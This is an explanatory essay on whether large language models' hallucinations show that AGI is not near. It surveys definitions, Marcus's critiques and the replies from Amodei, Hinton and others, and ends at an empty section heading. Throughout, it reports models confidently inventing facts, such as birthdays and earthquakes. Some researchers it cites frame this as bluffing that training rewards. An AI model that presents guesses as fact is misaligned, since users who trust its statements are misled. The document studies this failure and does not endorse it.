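# Hallucination as Evidence Against Near-Term Artificial General Intelligence: The Argument and Its Rebuttals

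## Hallucination, general intelligence and the form of the argument

Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and produce new text in reply to a prompt. They sometimes state false things fluently and with no sign of doubt. Researchers use the term hallucination for content that a model presents as fact but that is false, invented or unsupported by its source. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system that would match people across most cognitive tasks, though writers define it differently. Some critics of current AI infer from the persistence of hallucination that AGI is not close. The strength of that inference depends on what the two terms mean and on a couple of premises that tend to go unstated.

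### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the tokens that actually come next more probable. This produces a base model. Further training, known as post-training, shapes how the model answers questions and when it declines to answer.

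No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) explains that factual accuracy is not the explicit goal of the process. The output is accurate to the extent that the true continuation is also the probable one. This works very well for the capital of France, because the training text contains the right answer many times. The birthday of a little-known person may appear once or not at all, but the text contains a vast number of other birthdays, so the model puts probability on things that look like dates and produces one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

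The same paper generalizes the point by dividing all plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors. A base model is a probability distribution over these strings, and its error rate is the total probability it assigns to the errors. The model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by sampling from this distribution.

Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination comes from "mere autocomplete", because human speakers also produce one word at a time and the analysis covers any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts the next word. They also cite earlier work in which a model's internal activations helped to predict whether its answers were accurate, which is evidence that a model can carry information about which of its sentences are unreliable. A model that only ever output "I don't know" would make no errors, so generating text from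 probabilities does not make falsehoods logically inevitable. Useful models still produce many falsehoods, for reasons to do with what their training and grading reward.

### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers at least three faults. The most familiar is a false claim about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The second fault is unfaithfulness to a supplied source. In an example from the same paper, a news article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary says it exceeded them. The third is faulty reasoning, such as Cossio's example of a step-by-step mathematical solution with one wrong arithmetic operation.

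The oldest sense of "hallucination" is unfaithfulness to a source. Liu and colleagues trace the term from machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarization and then to any fluent falsehood. The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in another. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering would call it correct.

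They propose that every test of hallucination specify three things: a reference world (a document, a database, the state of a web page), the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in the reference world. The proposal mostly makes assumptions explicit, but this is useful because a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" can't be interpreted until all three are specified.

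Other definitions are much broader. In their survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same three headings, but by faithfulness they mainly mean following the user's instructions. If someone asks when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated, and the model gives the right date but omits the opponent, they count this as a mild hallucination. Their formal definition is broader still, covering any response outside the set of acceptable answers. Read literally, it would include "I don't know" unless someone had listed that as acceptable. The categories also overlap, as the survey warns. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. That error could be classed as contradicting the prompt or as bad counting.

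By contrast, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a confident incorrect answer. A model that expresses uncertainty is not hallucinating, in their view, because the reader has been warned. They audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed a small sample of 24 first authors of these papers. Of the 24, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 said that their own work had done so.

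Kim's group then classifies confident errors by rephrasing the question without adding hints, varying the instructions and sampling settings, and checking whether the right answer ever appears. If it does, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.) If no variant yields either the right answer or an admission of uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation, a term from clinical neurology for false narratives that fill gaps in memory. Other researchers use "confabulation" to replace "hallucination" in general. Trying more phrasings can turn an apparent confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of errors for which the model cannot reach the right answer. In practice,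 the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world, as when an agent tries to click a "Submit" button that does not exist. They hold that a model that gives confident answers because its training rewarded confidence is instead making an incentive error. Yet that is very close to what Kalai and colleagues mean by hallucination, which is a guess under uncertainty, like a student bluffing in an exam. The formal definition in Liu's paper also includes such guesses, since a bluffed birthday is a false claim about the reference world. The disagreement bears directly on AGI because a wrong picture of the world looks like evidence about intelligence, while a habit of guessing looks more like evidence about training.

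### Three kinds of AGI definition

The oldest of the three defines intelligence by success at goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and give the idea a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment in E, the set of all computable environments. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does superbly in one environment and nothing in the rest. The formula sets no threshold at which an agent becomes "general", so anyone using it for AGI has to add one.

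Reliability matters in this definition only through its effect on average reward. An agent that always earns 0.9 has the same V as one that earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time. Hallucination therefore lowers V only by reducing the average reward. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* places robustness at the core of Legg and Hutter's definition. This is right about robustness across environments, but the formula does not separately require consistency within one. The weighting does make failures in simple environments lower the score far more than failures in complex ones, which should help critics who cite errors on easy questions. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the justification for the weights, which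 relies on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human cognition as the standard, requiring a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities includes retrieving knowledge without hallucinating, so reliability is explicitly part of the definition, at least for memory. But educated adults misremember things, so a system could meet the standard with an error rate well above zero.

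The last kind is economic. The charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention reliability but implies some, since a system that needs a person to check every line is not highly autonomous, and one whose mistakes cost more than its work is worth does not outperform anybody. How much reliability a system needs depends on the job. A wrong line in a draft does little harm if an editor will read it anyway, but a wrong dose can injure a patient. Because the charter says "most", a system could also qualify while remaining unfit for the minority of work that tolerates almost no error. Hendrycks and colleagues call the economic sense "economy-level" AI to distinguish it from their own, "human-level" AI. OpenAI's new principles give AGI less prominence than the charter did, according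 to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### The argument, premise by premise

"Near-term" has no agreed date either. In this dispute it generally means the next few years, perhaps five, as against a decade or several decades. It is easy to slide between "not yet", "not soon" and "never". Quattrociocchi and colleagues, for instance, argue that current systems are not AGI and offer no date for when one might arrive. A claim about the near term needs more than that, because it has to say something about how fast things can change. Set out in full, the argument runs:

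1. Current systems hallucinate persistently.
2. General intelligence requires not hallucinating in this way; or else hallucination reveals that the systems lack some ability which general intelligence requires.
3. The fault, or the missing ability behind it, will not be fixed soon.
4. No other route to AGI is close.
5. Therefore AGI is not near.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 as stated. Kalai and colleagues (four authors, three of them at OpenAI) wrote in September 2025 that hallucinations were still present in the latest models, and the June 2026 version of the paper by Liu and colleagues describes them as a persistent problem in frontier systems. These are remarks in introductions rather than measurements, and people still disagree about how often models hallucinate, on what kinds of question, and whether the rate is falling. The argument also needs "hallucinate" to mean the same thing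 in premises 1 and 2. Under a definition as broad as the one in Li and colleagues, premise 1 is trivially true, but premise 2 would then require a general intelligence never to slip in arithmetic or skip half of a question, a standard no person meets.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which combines two different arguments. The first half makes freedom from hallucination a requirement, while the second treats hallucination as a symptom of an underlying deficit. A system trained to say "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would meet the requirement but might still have the deficit. Liu and colleagues describe such a case, in which a web agent's picture of the page leaves out a button that is there. If the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, it reports that it is unsure how to proceed instead of hallucinating, but it still fails the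 task.

People who reply that humans also make things up are disputing the requirement, because the only general intelligence anyone has seen does not meet it. People who hold that reliability is separate from general capability reject both halves, since on their view a system can be capable of nearly everything but perform inconsistently. Whether the requirement holds depends on the definition of AGI. It fails outright under Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts only average reward. It holds under the human-cognition standard, but only to the extent that a system must be as reliable as an educated adult. Under the economic standard, it varies with the job.

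Optimists about training and the critics disagree about premise 3, which requires the hallucination rate to stay, for the next several years, above the level general intelligence can tolerate. Kalai and colleagues think that changing how benchmarks score uncertain answers would suppress much of the problem. Cossio relays mathematical arguments that hallucination can never be wholly eliminated, as do Li and colleagues. These arguments don't establish premise 3, because the rate could soon fall below the tolerable level even if some errors always remain. Many who see reliability as a separate matter accept a mild version of premise 3, that dependable systems will take longer, but deny that this delays general capability.

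Premise 4 is usually left unstated, but the argument is invalid without it, because premises 1 to 3 concern language models and the conclusion concerns AGI by any means. Critics who think language models are a dead end tend to accept premise 4. One way to dispute it is to bet on a different design. A more modest way is to put the same model inside ordinary software that gives it tools and rejects outputs that fail a test or a source lookup, so that the system as a whole seldom hallucinates even though the model still does. A defender of the argument has to answer this objection, but can treat it either as a fix under premise 3 or as another route under premise 4.

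## The case that hallucination shows AGI is not near

Most of the case comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who says he began complaining about hallucination in 2001. He tends to present four arguments as one. They concern what "general intelligence" means, what hallucination reveals about how a model works internally, how long the problem has lasted, and whether work that somebody has to check is worth much. A good argument that language models alone are not AGI can still leave open when AGI will arrive.

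### Reliability as part of the definition

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in a letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and at greater length in Marcus's newsletter. In the longer version, they argue that researchers coined the term AGI for systems whose competence carries over to unfamiliar tasks and shifting goals, as opposed to systems that do well on a fixed list of tasks. On this understanding, reliability is part of general intelligence rather than something engineers add later, and a model that answers a question correctly but fails when someone rewords it had only the ability to handle the original wording.

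Their evidence includes medical tests by Gu and colleagues (2025), in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable when conditions changed slightly. Models that answer correctly without the information they should need are presumably relying on something else. In a summary quoted in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro accuses people who announce AGI of replacing robustness, generalization and reliability with benchmark agreement.

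The argument is valid. If general intelligence includes reliability and current systems are unreliable, then current systems lack general intelligence. Its weakness is that the reply doesn't specify how reliable a system must be, so it is unclear whether a system that gets one question in fifty wrong qualifies. The definition is also open to dispute. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, complains that Marcus helped to write one definition of AGI and then moved the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Each side accuses the other of changing the standard for AGI.

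Even if Marcus and his co-authors are right about the word, their conclusion is about current systems. It supports "AGI is not near" only when combined with a separate claim about how fast reliability is improving.

### Invention as a symptom

The idea that hallucination reveals a deeper deficit goes back to Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The book, which is about human cognition, devotes a chapter each to three things that Marcus thought a mind needs and that the standard neural networks of the time lacked. The first is relations between variables, which are rules that hold for any input, such as "the output is the same as the input". The second is structured representation, which distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The third is the representation of individuals, which lets a mind keep track of a particular dog and its history as well as know about dogs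 in general.

Marcus had tested the part about rules in 1998, as he recounts in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with the journalist Leah Hoffmann. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some even numbers they had never seen but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the last output digit was always 0 during training, and nothing linked it to the last input digit. Given 7, which is 0111, a network trained this way will tend to return 0110, which is 6. Someone who understands the rule "repeat what you received" doesn't need to see odd numbers first. Marcus concluded that neural networks interpolate well between their training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them, and he holds that today's far larger networks have the same limit. In the interview he cites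 work by six Apple researchers who found that language models break down on problems far enough from their training data.

The birthday that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai shows how this kind of gap could produce a hallucination. In a database with one record per person, the birthday field either holds a date or is empty, and a program can check which. On Marcus's account, a language model has no such record and instead generates something that fits its general associations between people and dates. He told Hoffmann that the models have no real representation of what a man, a woman or a boat is. He blames this for their absurd answers to river-crossing puzzles and for the failure of the instruction "don't hallucinate", since a model that can't check a sentence against a fact can't follow that instruction.

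The February reply adds a comparison of people and models as judges of news sources. Loru and colleagues (2025) gave both the same task under the same conditions, and the final ratings often matched. But when evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings even if the uncertainty was explicit in the material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this substitution of plausibility for evaluation "epistemia".

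This argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction. One of the main points in the same reply is a reason for caution about it, because similar behavior can come from quite different processes. Herrnstein and Loveland (1964) trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do this with new photographs too, but nobody concludes that they reason as people do. Similar mistakes can also have different causes. A model might invent a birthday because it has no record of the date, or because its training rewarded guessing over giving no answer, which is the explanation Kalai and colleagues favor. Kim's group also found confident errors that disappeared when they rephrased the question, so in those cases the model could reach the right answer. It is also unclear whether general intelligence needs anything like database records. *Gary Marcus’s Kluge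 and the benchmark of perfection*, an essay on Marcus's book about the human mind, objects that he holds people to the standard of computer memory as well.

The theory specifically predicts failure on unfamiliar problems, so such failure is better evidence that the ability is missing than hallucination is. That evidence has changed with results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts systems into novel puzzle environments and measures how efficiently they learn to solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a provider-specific harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organizes the benchmark, also reported that Astra wrote compact symbolic models of the environments, recording the current state, the lengths of mechanisms and what each control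 did.

Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this result "extraordinarily vindicating" in his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A world model here is an internal account of what exists in a situation and what would happen if something changed. The result supports his view that such models matter. It also counts against the view that systems built around language models can't form them, though ARC-AGI-3's puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the outside world. Marcus also complained that little is known about how Astra works, which makes it hard to say how much of the result is due to the language model and how much to the software around it.

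If the diagnosis is right, scaling up the same training won't remove hallucination. That is a serious argument that language models alone will not become AGI, but it affects estimates of when AGI will arrive only if the missing part is hard to add.

### The persistence of the fault

Marcus wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* in August 2023 that he had been complaining about hallucination for 22 years while people kept promising a solution that never came. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he repeated the point in a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, saying that researchers had assured him for a quarter of a century that they would fix it next year with a little more data.

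A better version of this argument relies more on the results of the investment than on broken promises. If scale cured hallucination, a very large increase in scale should have made a clear difference. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus points to Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that used 15 times the computing power of its predecessor. When he tried it, it confidently reported a magnitude-5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had not happened. He also found hallucinations in systems that use extra computation to reason before they answer. On this reading, well-funded laboratories with a strong incentive to eliminate hallucination have tried for years without success.

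This argument extrapolates from a track record, so it bears on timing more directly than the other arguments do, but it isn't very strong. The count of 22 or 25 years includes a long period when the networks were tiny and few people were trying to make them state facts. The relevant run of failures is much shorter, and it shows only that hallucination still happens, which would be true even if the error rate had fallen from one answer in three to one in a hundred.

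In 2023, Marcus listed hallucination with two other unsolved problems, an inability to work reliably with outside tools and instability from month to month, and saw no concrete reason to think that a solution to any of them was imminent. Three years later, Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) describes Astra as using tools to complete multi-step jobs. The description follows OpenAI's account and doesn't prove reliability, but there has clearly been progress on the tool problem. Hallucination might turn out to be the hardest of the three to solve, but its inclusion in the list doesn't show that.

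Speech recognition has a longer record of missed predictions. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years off, and that they kept saying so for decades. In public predictions compiled in 2005, Bill Gates variously expected speech recognition to become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. Meeting the original expectations took nearly thirty more years and, in Pieraccini's words, "a completely different technology". A sceptic who extrapolated from the missed predictions would have been right for years and then wrong. The case fits Marcus's belief that a new method may be necessary, but it also shows that repeated failures of old methods are weak evidence of when a new one will arrive.

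Still, his scepticism has held up reasonably well against the forecasts he was answering. In 2023 he doubted a projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AGI would arrive in two to three years. That period ended in the summer of 2026 without a system that critics or the ARC Prize Foundation would call AGI. On 3 September, though, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on Astra as the moment AGI was created, so on the most generous definition Amodei's projection was wrong by a matter of weeks.

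### The cost of checking

Marcus's practical argument is that a system hasn't replaced a competent person if a competent person still has to check all its output. He wrote in 2023 that programmers like AI assistance because they have the training to find and fix its frequent errors. Other users fare worse. A judge harshly criticized a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the lawyer effectively had to promise never to do so unsupervised again.

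A little arithmetic makes the argument stronger than it first looks. Suppose a person needs time T to do a job alone, time c to check the machine's version, and time r to repair it when it is wrong, which happens with probability p. Using the machine saves time only if

$$c + p\,r < T$$

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. If a model does it instead, checking the output takes 40 minutes, and one output in five contains an error that takes 60 minutes to repair. The person then spends an average of 52 minutes per task, saving only eight. With a tenfold lower error rate, the average is still about 41 minutes, almost all of it spent checking. The large saving comes when the person can stop checking, which requires errors to be so rare or so harmless that the expected harm from missing them is less than the value of the time saved.

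Marcus and his co-authors also cite economic evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu (2025) that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. In a New Year interview with 아시아경제, a South Korean business daily, Marcus described "work slop", in which errors create so much rework that productivity falls. The newspaper cites an MIT report in which 95% of companies had seen no visible return on their AI investment. More recently, Marcus has pointed to companies that rehired people after extravagant claims about replacing them.

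This is a good argument about the present if AGI is defined economically, but it is more mixed as evidence about capability. Firms can see poor returns because they haven't reorganized around a tool. Marcus himself attributes the AI companies' trouble making a profit partly to price wars among rivals with similar models, which can ruin profits even when the systems are very capable.

Poor returns are also a bad guide to when AGI will arrive. In the example above, cutting errors by 90% raised the saving from eight minutes to about nineteen, but then dropping the check would save the whole hour. Economic statistics could therefore look disappointing until shortly before the systems became reliable enough to work unchecked. The argument needs a further premise, either that reliability will improve slowly or, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued, that errors will multiply over long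 tasks.

### From "not by this method" to "not soon"

Marcus doesn't think AGI is impossible, and he doesn't claim to know when it will come. At a December 2025 summit covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he said that language models would probably never deliver the promised revolution but that AGI could. He proposes a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of classical AI. He compares this combination to Daniel Kahneman's two modes of human thought, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. He told Hoffmann that the combination would not be enough by itself to produce a system that can observe something and build a structured account of how it works, and he told 아시아경제 that AGI would also need ideas nobody has had yet.

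In the interview with Hoffmann, Marcus said that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". That doesn't support the claim that AGI is not near. Someone who thinks the missing idea could come tomorrow should give some weight to an early date, while also being suspicious of anyone who promises one.

Even if this method won't produce AGI, concluding that AGI is not near requires a premise about where the effort is going. Marcus supplied it in 2025, when he called AGI increasingly unlikely in the near term and said that virtually every company was following "essentially the same playbook". If all the money is going into a method that won't produce AGI, then another method has to be found, funded and developed, which takes time. Marcus had earlier told Hoffmann that investors' enthusiasm for language models left no room for anything else. In the same answer, though,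 he named an exception, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program for predicting protein structures that he classes as neurosymbolic and work on which had just won a Nobel Prize.

This premise has since become much harder to defend, partly because of what Marcus now says. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports an interview published on 7 November 2026 in which he maintained that companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and don't want to admit it. If he is right that this makes them neurosymbolic, the industry stopped following the single playbook some time ago and is funding a version of his proposal. He can reply that these hybrids are crude, as he told 아시아경제 that AGI would require a much more sophisticated integration of neural and symbolic AI. But then the case for a long wait depends on how capable crude hybrids can become,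 and his older arguments about pure language models don't settle that.

### Marcus's position in autumn 2026

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus accepted that it looked like a genuine advance, but called his view very tentative. He denied that its ARC-AGI-3 scores proved AGI. He expected it to do best in areas where software can verify the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He wrote that "THE key question" was how robust its ability to build symbolic models is. He had earlier complained that the models had no proper representations of things, but he now grants that Astra can build some and asks how dependably it does so.

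Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and, as Expansión reports, held that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions. He has most recently measured AI against the ten tasks in a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. On 3 September Marcus knew of no system that had managed any of them. By 6 September he thought Astra might satisfy one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

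In October, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), he wrote mostly about scams, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking, and noted that AI had so far affected employment less than some people expected. He had told 아시아경제 in the New Year interview that AI could well be replacing workers in earnest in twenty years. That is roughly the closest he has recently come to giving a date, and it is about jobs rather than AGI.

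In 2023 he saw no reason to expect the reliability problem to be solved soon. His November post, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), allows that there is "an argument that things are improving" but replies that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He still finds the systems poor at following instructions, though he concedes that some future AI may be better and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. Investors' returns depend on prices, debt and competition as well as on how fast the models become reliable, so he could be right about the bubble and wrong about how far away AGI is.

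## The reply that people also make things up

People are the one agreed example of general intelligence, and they often misremember, misquote and misjudge. This is a good answer to the claim in premise 2 that general intelligence requires freedom from hallucination, but a weaker answer to the claim that hallucination is a symptom. A person and a machine can make the same mistake for different reasons, and only one of them may lack something important.

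### A standard that no person meets

Dario Amodei gave the best-known version of the reply in May 2025, when a TechCrunch reporter asked him about hallucination at Anthropic's first developer event. *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (Gülen, 2025) reports his answer that "it really depends how you measure it", but that models probably hallucinate less often than people do, though in "surprising ways". Amodei had earlier written that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, and he did not think hallucination was necessarily an obstacle to it.

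His two claims are independent. Models could hallucinate far more than people without delaying AGI, if the software around them caught the errors. They could also hallucinate less than people and still be unfit for most work, if their rare errors fell where nobody thought to look. That makes his remark about surprise a significant concession, since a colleague who makes one mistake a month in an unpredictable place can be harder to work with than one who makes five in places everybody knows to check.

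Chen and colleagues made a bolder claim in Nature in February 2026, that current language models already have general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and remove conditions they think people have wrongly added. According to Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the university, these include perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design and superhuman ability. Chen told her that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and that no human knows everything or solves every problem.

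The positive argument is an inference to the best explanation. We don't look inside other people's heads to verify that they understand; we infer it from what they say and do. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates until intelligence is the best explanation. Chen's group wants machines judged the same way and sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which they can cite a 2025 experiment at the same university. Judges in that experiment took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The next tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. The group holds that frontier models have reached the first two tiers.

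They write only briefly about hallucination, in a passage that a philosopher quotes in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the essay on a site for academic philosophers. Hallucination is becoming less common, they write, but "it does not in any case disqualify general intelligence", since people are prone to false memories, biases and perceptual illusions and often assert them confidently. This rebuts the view that any hallucination at all rules out intelligence. But their definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, including recognizing that you don't know the answer to a question. Whether models can do that about as well as people is an empirical question, and the fact that people sometimes fail at it doesn't settle it.

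*Turing cycles*, a philosophical blog post about the Nature essay, suggests why the two sides talk past each other. It treats human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the essay's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another. A model could be much better than most people at mathematics and much worse at knowing the limits of its knowledge. Chen's group would count the first as strong evidence of general intelligence and the second as a forgivable weakness, while Marcus would do more or less the reverse.

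### Memory as reconstruction

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, supports the reply with an account of how memory works. He prefers the word "confabulation" to "hallucination", and *Confabulated memory and AI* (2026) quotes him as denying that there is "a file stored somewhere in your brain". On this account, people recall an event by rebuilding it from whatever traces remain and filling the gaps with what seems plausible, so the same process produces both the accurate details and the wrong ones. A neural network similarly generates text from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than from a stored library of its training text.

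Hinton has illustrated this with John Dean, the White House counsel who testified about Watergate in 1973, before the public knew that President Nixon had taped his conversations. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with transcripts of the tapes. Dean was wrong about almost everything Nixon said at a crucial meeting in September 1972, but he was right about what mattered most, that Nixon knew of the cover-up. Dean was under oath and seems to have believed what he said.

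The case supports Hinton's account of the process, but Dean's errors differ from some of the errors that models make. Dean had met Nixon many times, and his false details fitted a true general picture. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai had no such picture behind them. A model can also reconstruct material much more exactly than a person can. Marcus's evidence in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* includes long passages of New York Times articles that ChatGPT reproduced from brief prompts. Hinton is right that the network holds weights rather than files, but some of those weights can amount to a near-copy of a text, and the user can't easily tell when they do.

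At the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 19 October 2026, Hinton again argued that hallucinations don't prove that machines lack understanding. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports two reasons. The first is that people also reconstruct memories and confabulate about things they believe they know. The second is that models learn from human activity, so it is normal for them to repeat such patterns. The second reason is weaker because imitation explains why a model might repeat a popular misconception from its training text, but not why it would invent a birthday that nobody wrote down. Reconstruction explains the invented birthday better.

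Hinton also said at Starmus that if a far superior AI tells you something is true, you had better believe it. This is in tension with his point about confabulation, because if a system can understand a great deal and still make things up, its understanding is not by itself a reason to trust a particular statement. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, on the same panel, agreed that people had underestimated language models but insisted that their usefulness would depend on giving correct answers and having those answers checked.

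Scott Alexander gives a different version of the reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, arguing that the error is an ordinary human strategy without the usual restraint. He compares the model to a pupil who hasn't studied and doesn't know who invented the cotton gin. Guessing "Thomas Edison" would give the pupil a small chance of being right, but most pupils leave the answer blank because a wildly wrong answer is embarrassing. Embarrassment plays no part in a base model's training, so the model always guesses, and post-training then has to suppress the habit.

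Hinton's and Alexander's versions of this reply describe different states. Hinton compares models to people who confabulate, who in the clinical sense believe the false account and aren't concerned when someone points out the mistakes. Alexander claims, based on research into models' internal signals, that models are guessing, and a guesser suspects the answer is wrong. If Alexander is right, better incentives might fix much of the problem. If Hinton's comparison is closer, the model has no internal signal of doubt to report, and a person or another system will have to check the answer. Both could be true of different errors, which is another reason not to draw a single conclusion about intelligence from the overall hallucination rate.

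### How often people are wrong

Human memory can be very unreliable under the right conditions. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) had students listen to lists of twelve words, each closely associated with a word that was left out. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". When the students wrote down the words they remembered immediately afterwards, they included the missing word 40% of the time, and 55% of the time in a second experiment with an expanded set of lists. On a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had actually heard, and many reported a specific memory of hearing them.

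This is good evidence for Hinton's view that sincere, confident, false recall is a normal product of a healthy memory. But the experimenters built the lists to produce the error, and the 40% is the share of lists for which people recalled one particular word that wasn't there. It doesn't measure what share of a person's ordinary statements are false, just as a model's failure rate on trick questions doesn't measure how often it misleads its users.

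Published research comes closer to everyday professional work. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies that checked whether cited sources support the claims they are cited for, and estimated that 25.4% of citations contained an error and 11.9% a major one. Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000 citations and gave lower estimates of 16.9% and 8.0%. It found no significant improvement over time, so the lower figures probably reflect a different set of studies more than better scholarship.

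These numbers are strong evidence against the view that human experts reliably report what their sources say. The writers were specialists who could look at the source as they wrote, and in most cases editors and reviewers had read the result. Roughly one citation in six would count as a "hallucination" in the oldest sense of the word, unfaithfulness to a source. But the reviews mostly concern real papers that don't quite support the claim. We learn little from them about how often human authors cite papers that don't exist, the fault that made language models notorious among lawyers and librarians.

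None of this shows that models hallucinate less than people. Gülen's account of Amodei's remarks includes no measurement to support the comparison, which Amodei offered as a guess. Testing it would require an experiment in which people and models answer the same factual questions, with the same freedom to decline and no chance to look anything up, and someone counts each side's confident wrong answers. Nobody in this dispute appears to have cited such an experiment, and researchers usually compare models with other models when they test for hallucination.

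Even that experiment might not produce a clear winner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person faces 100 obscure questions, gets 5 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 90. A model gets 40 right and 30 wrong and declines 30. The person gave wrong answers to 5% of the questions and the model to 30%, so the model looks six times worse. But of the answers each gave, 50% of the person's were wrong and only 43% of the model's. The model also got eight times as many questions right. Amodei's hedge about measurement therefore matters, because which of the two looks worse depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of those answered.

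### Different processes behind the errors

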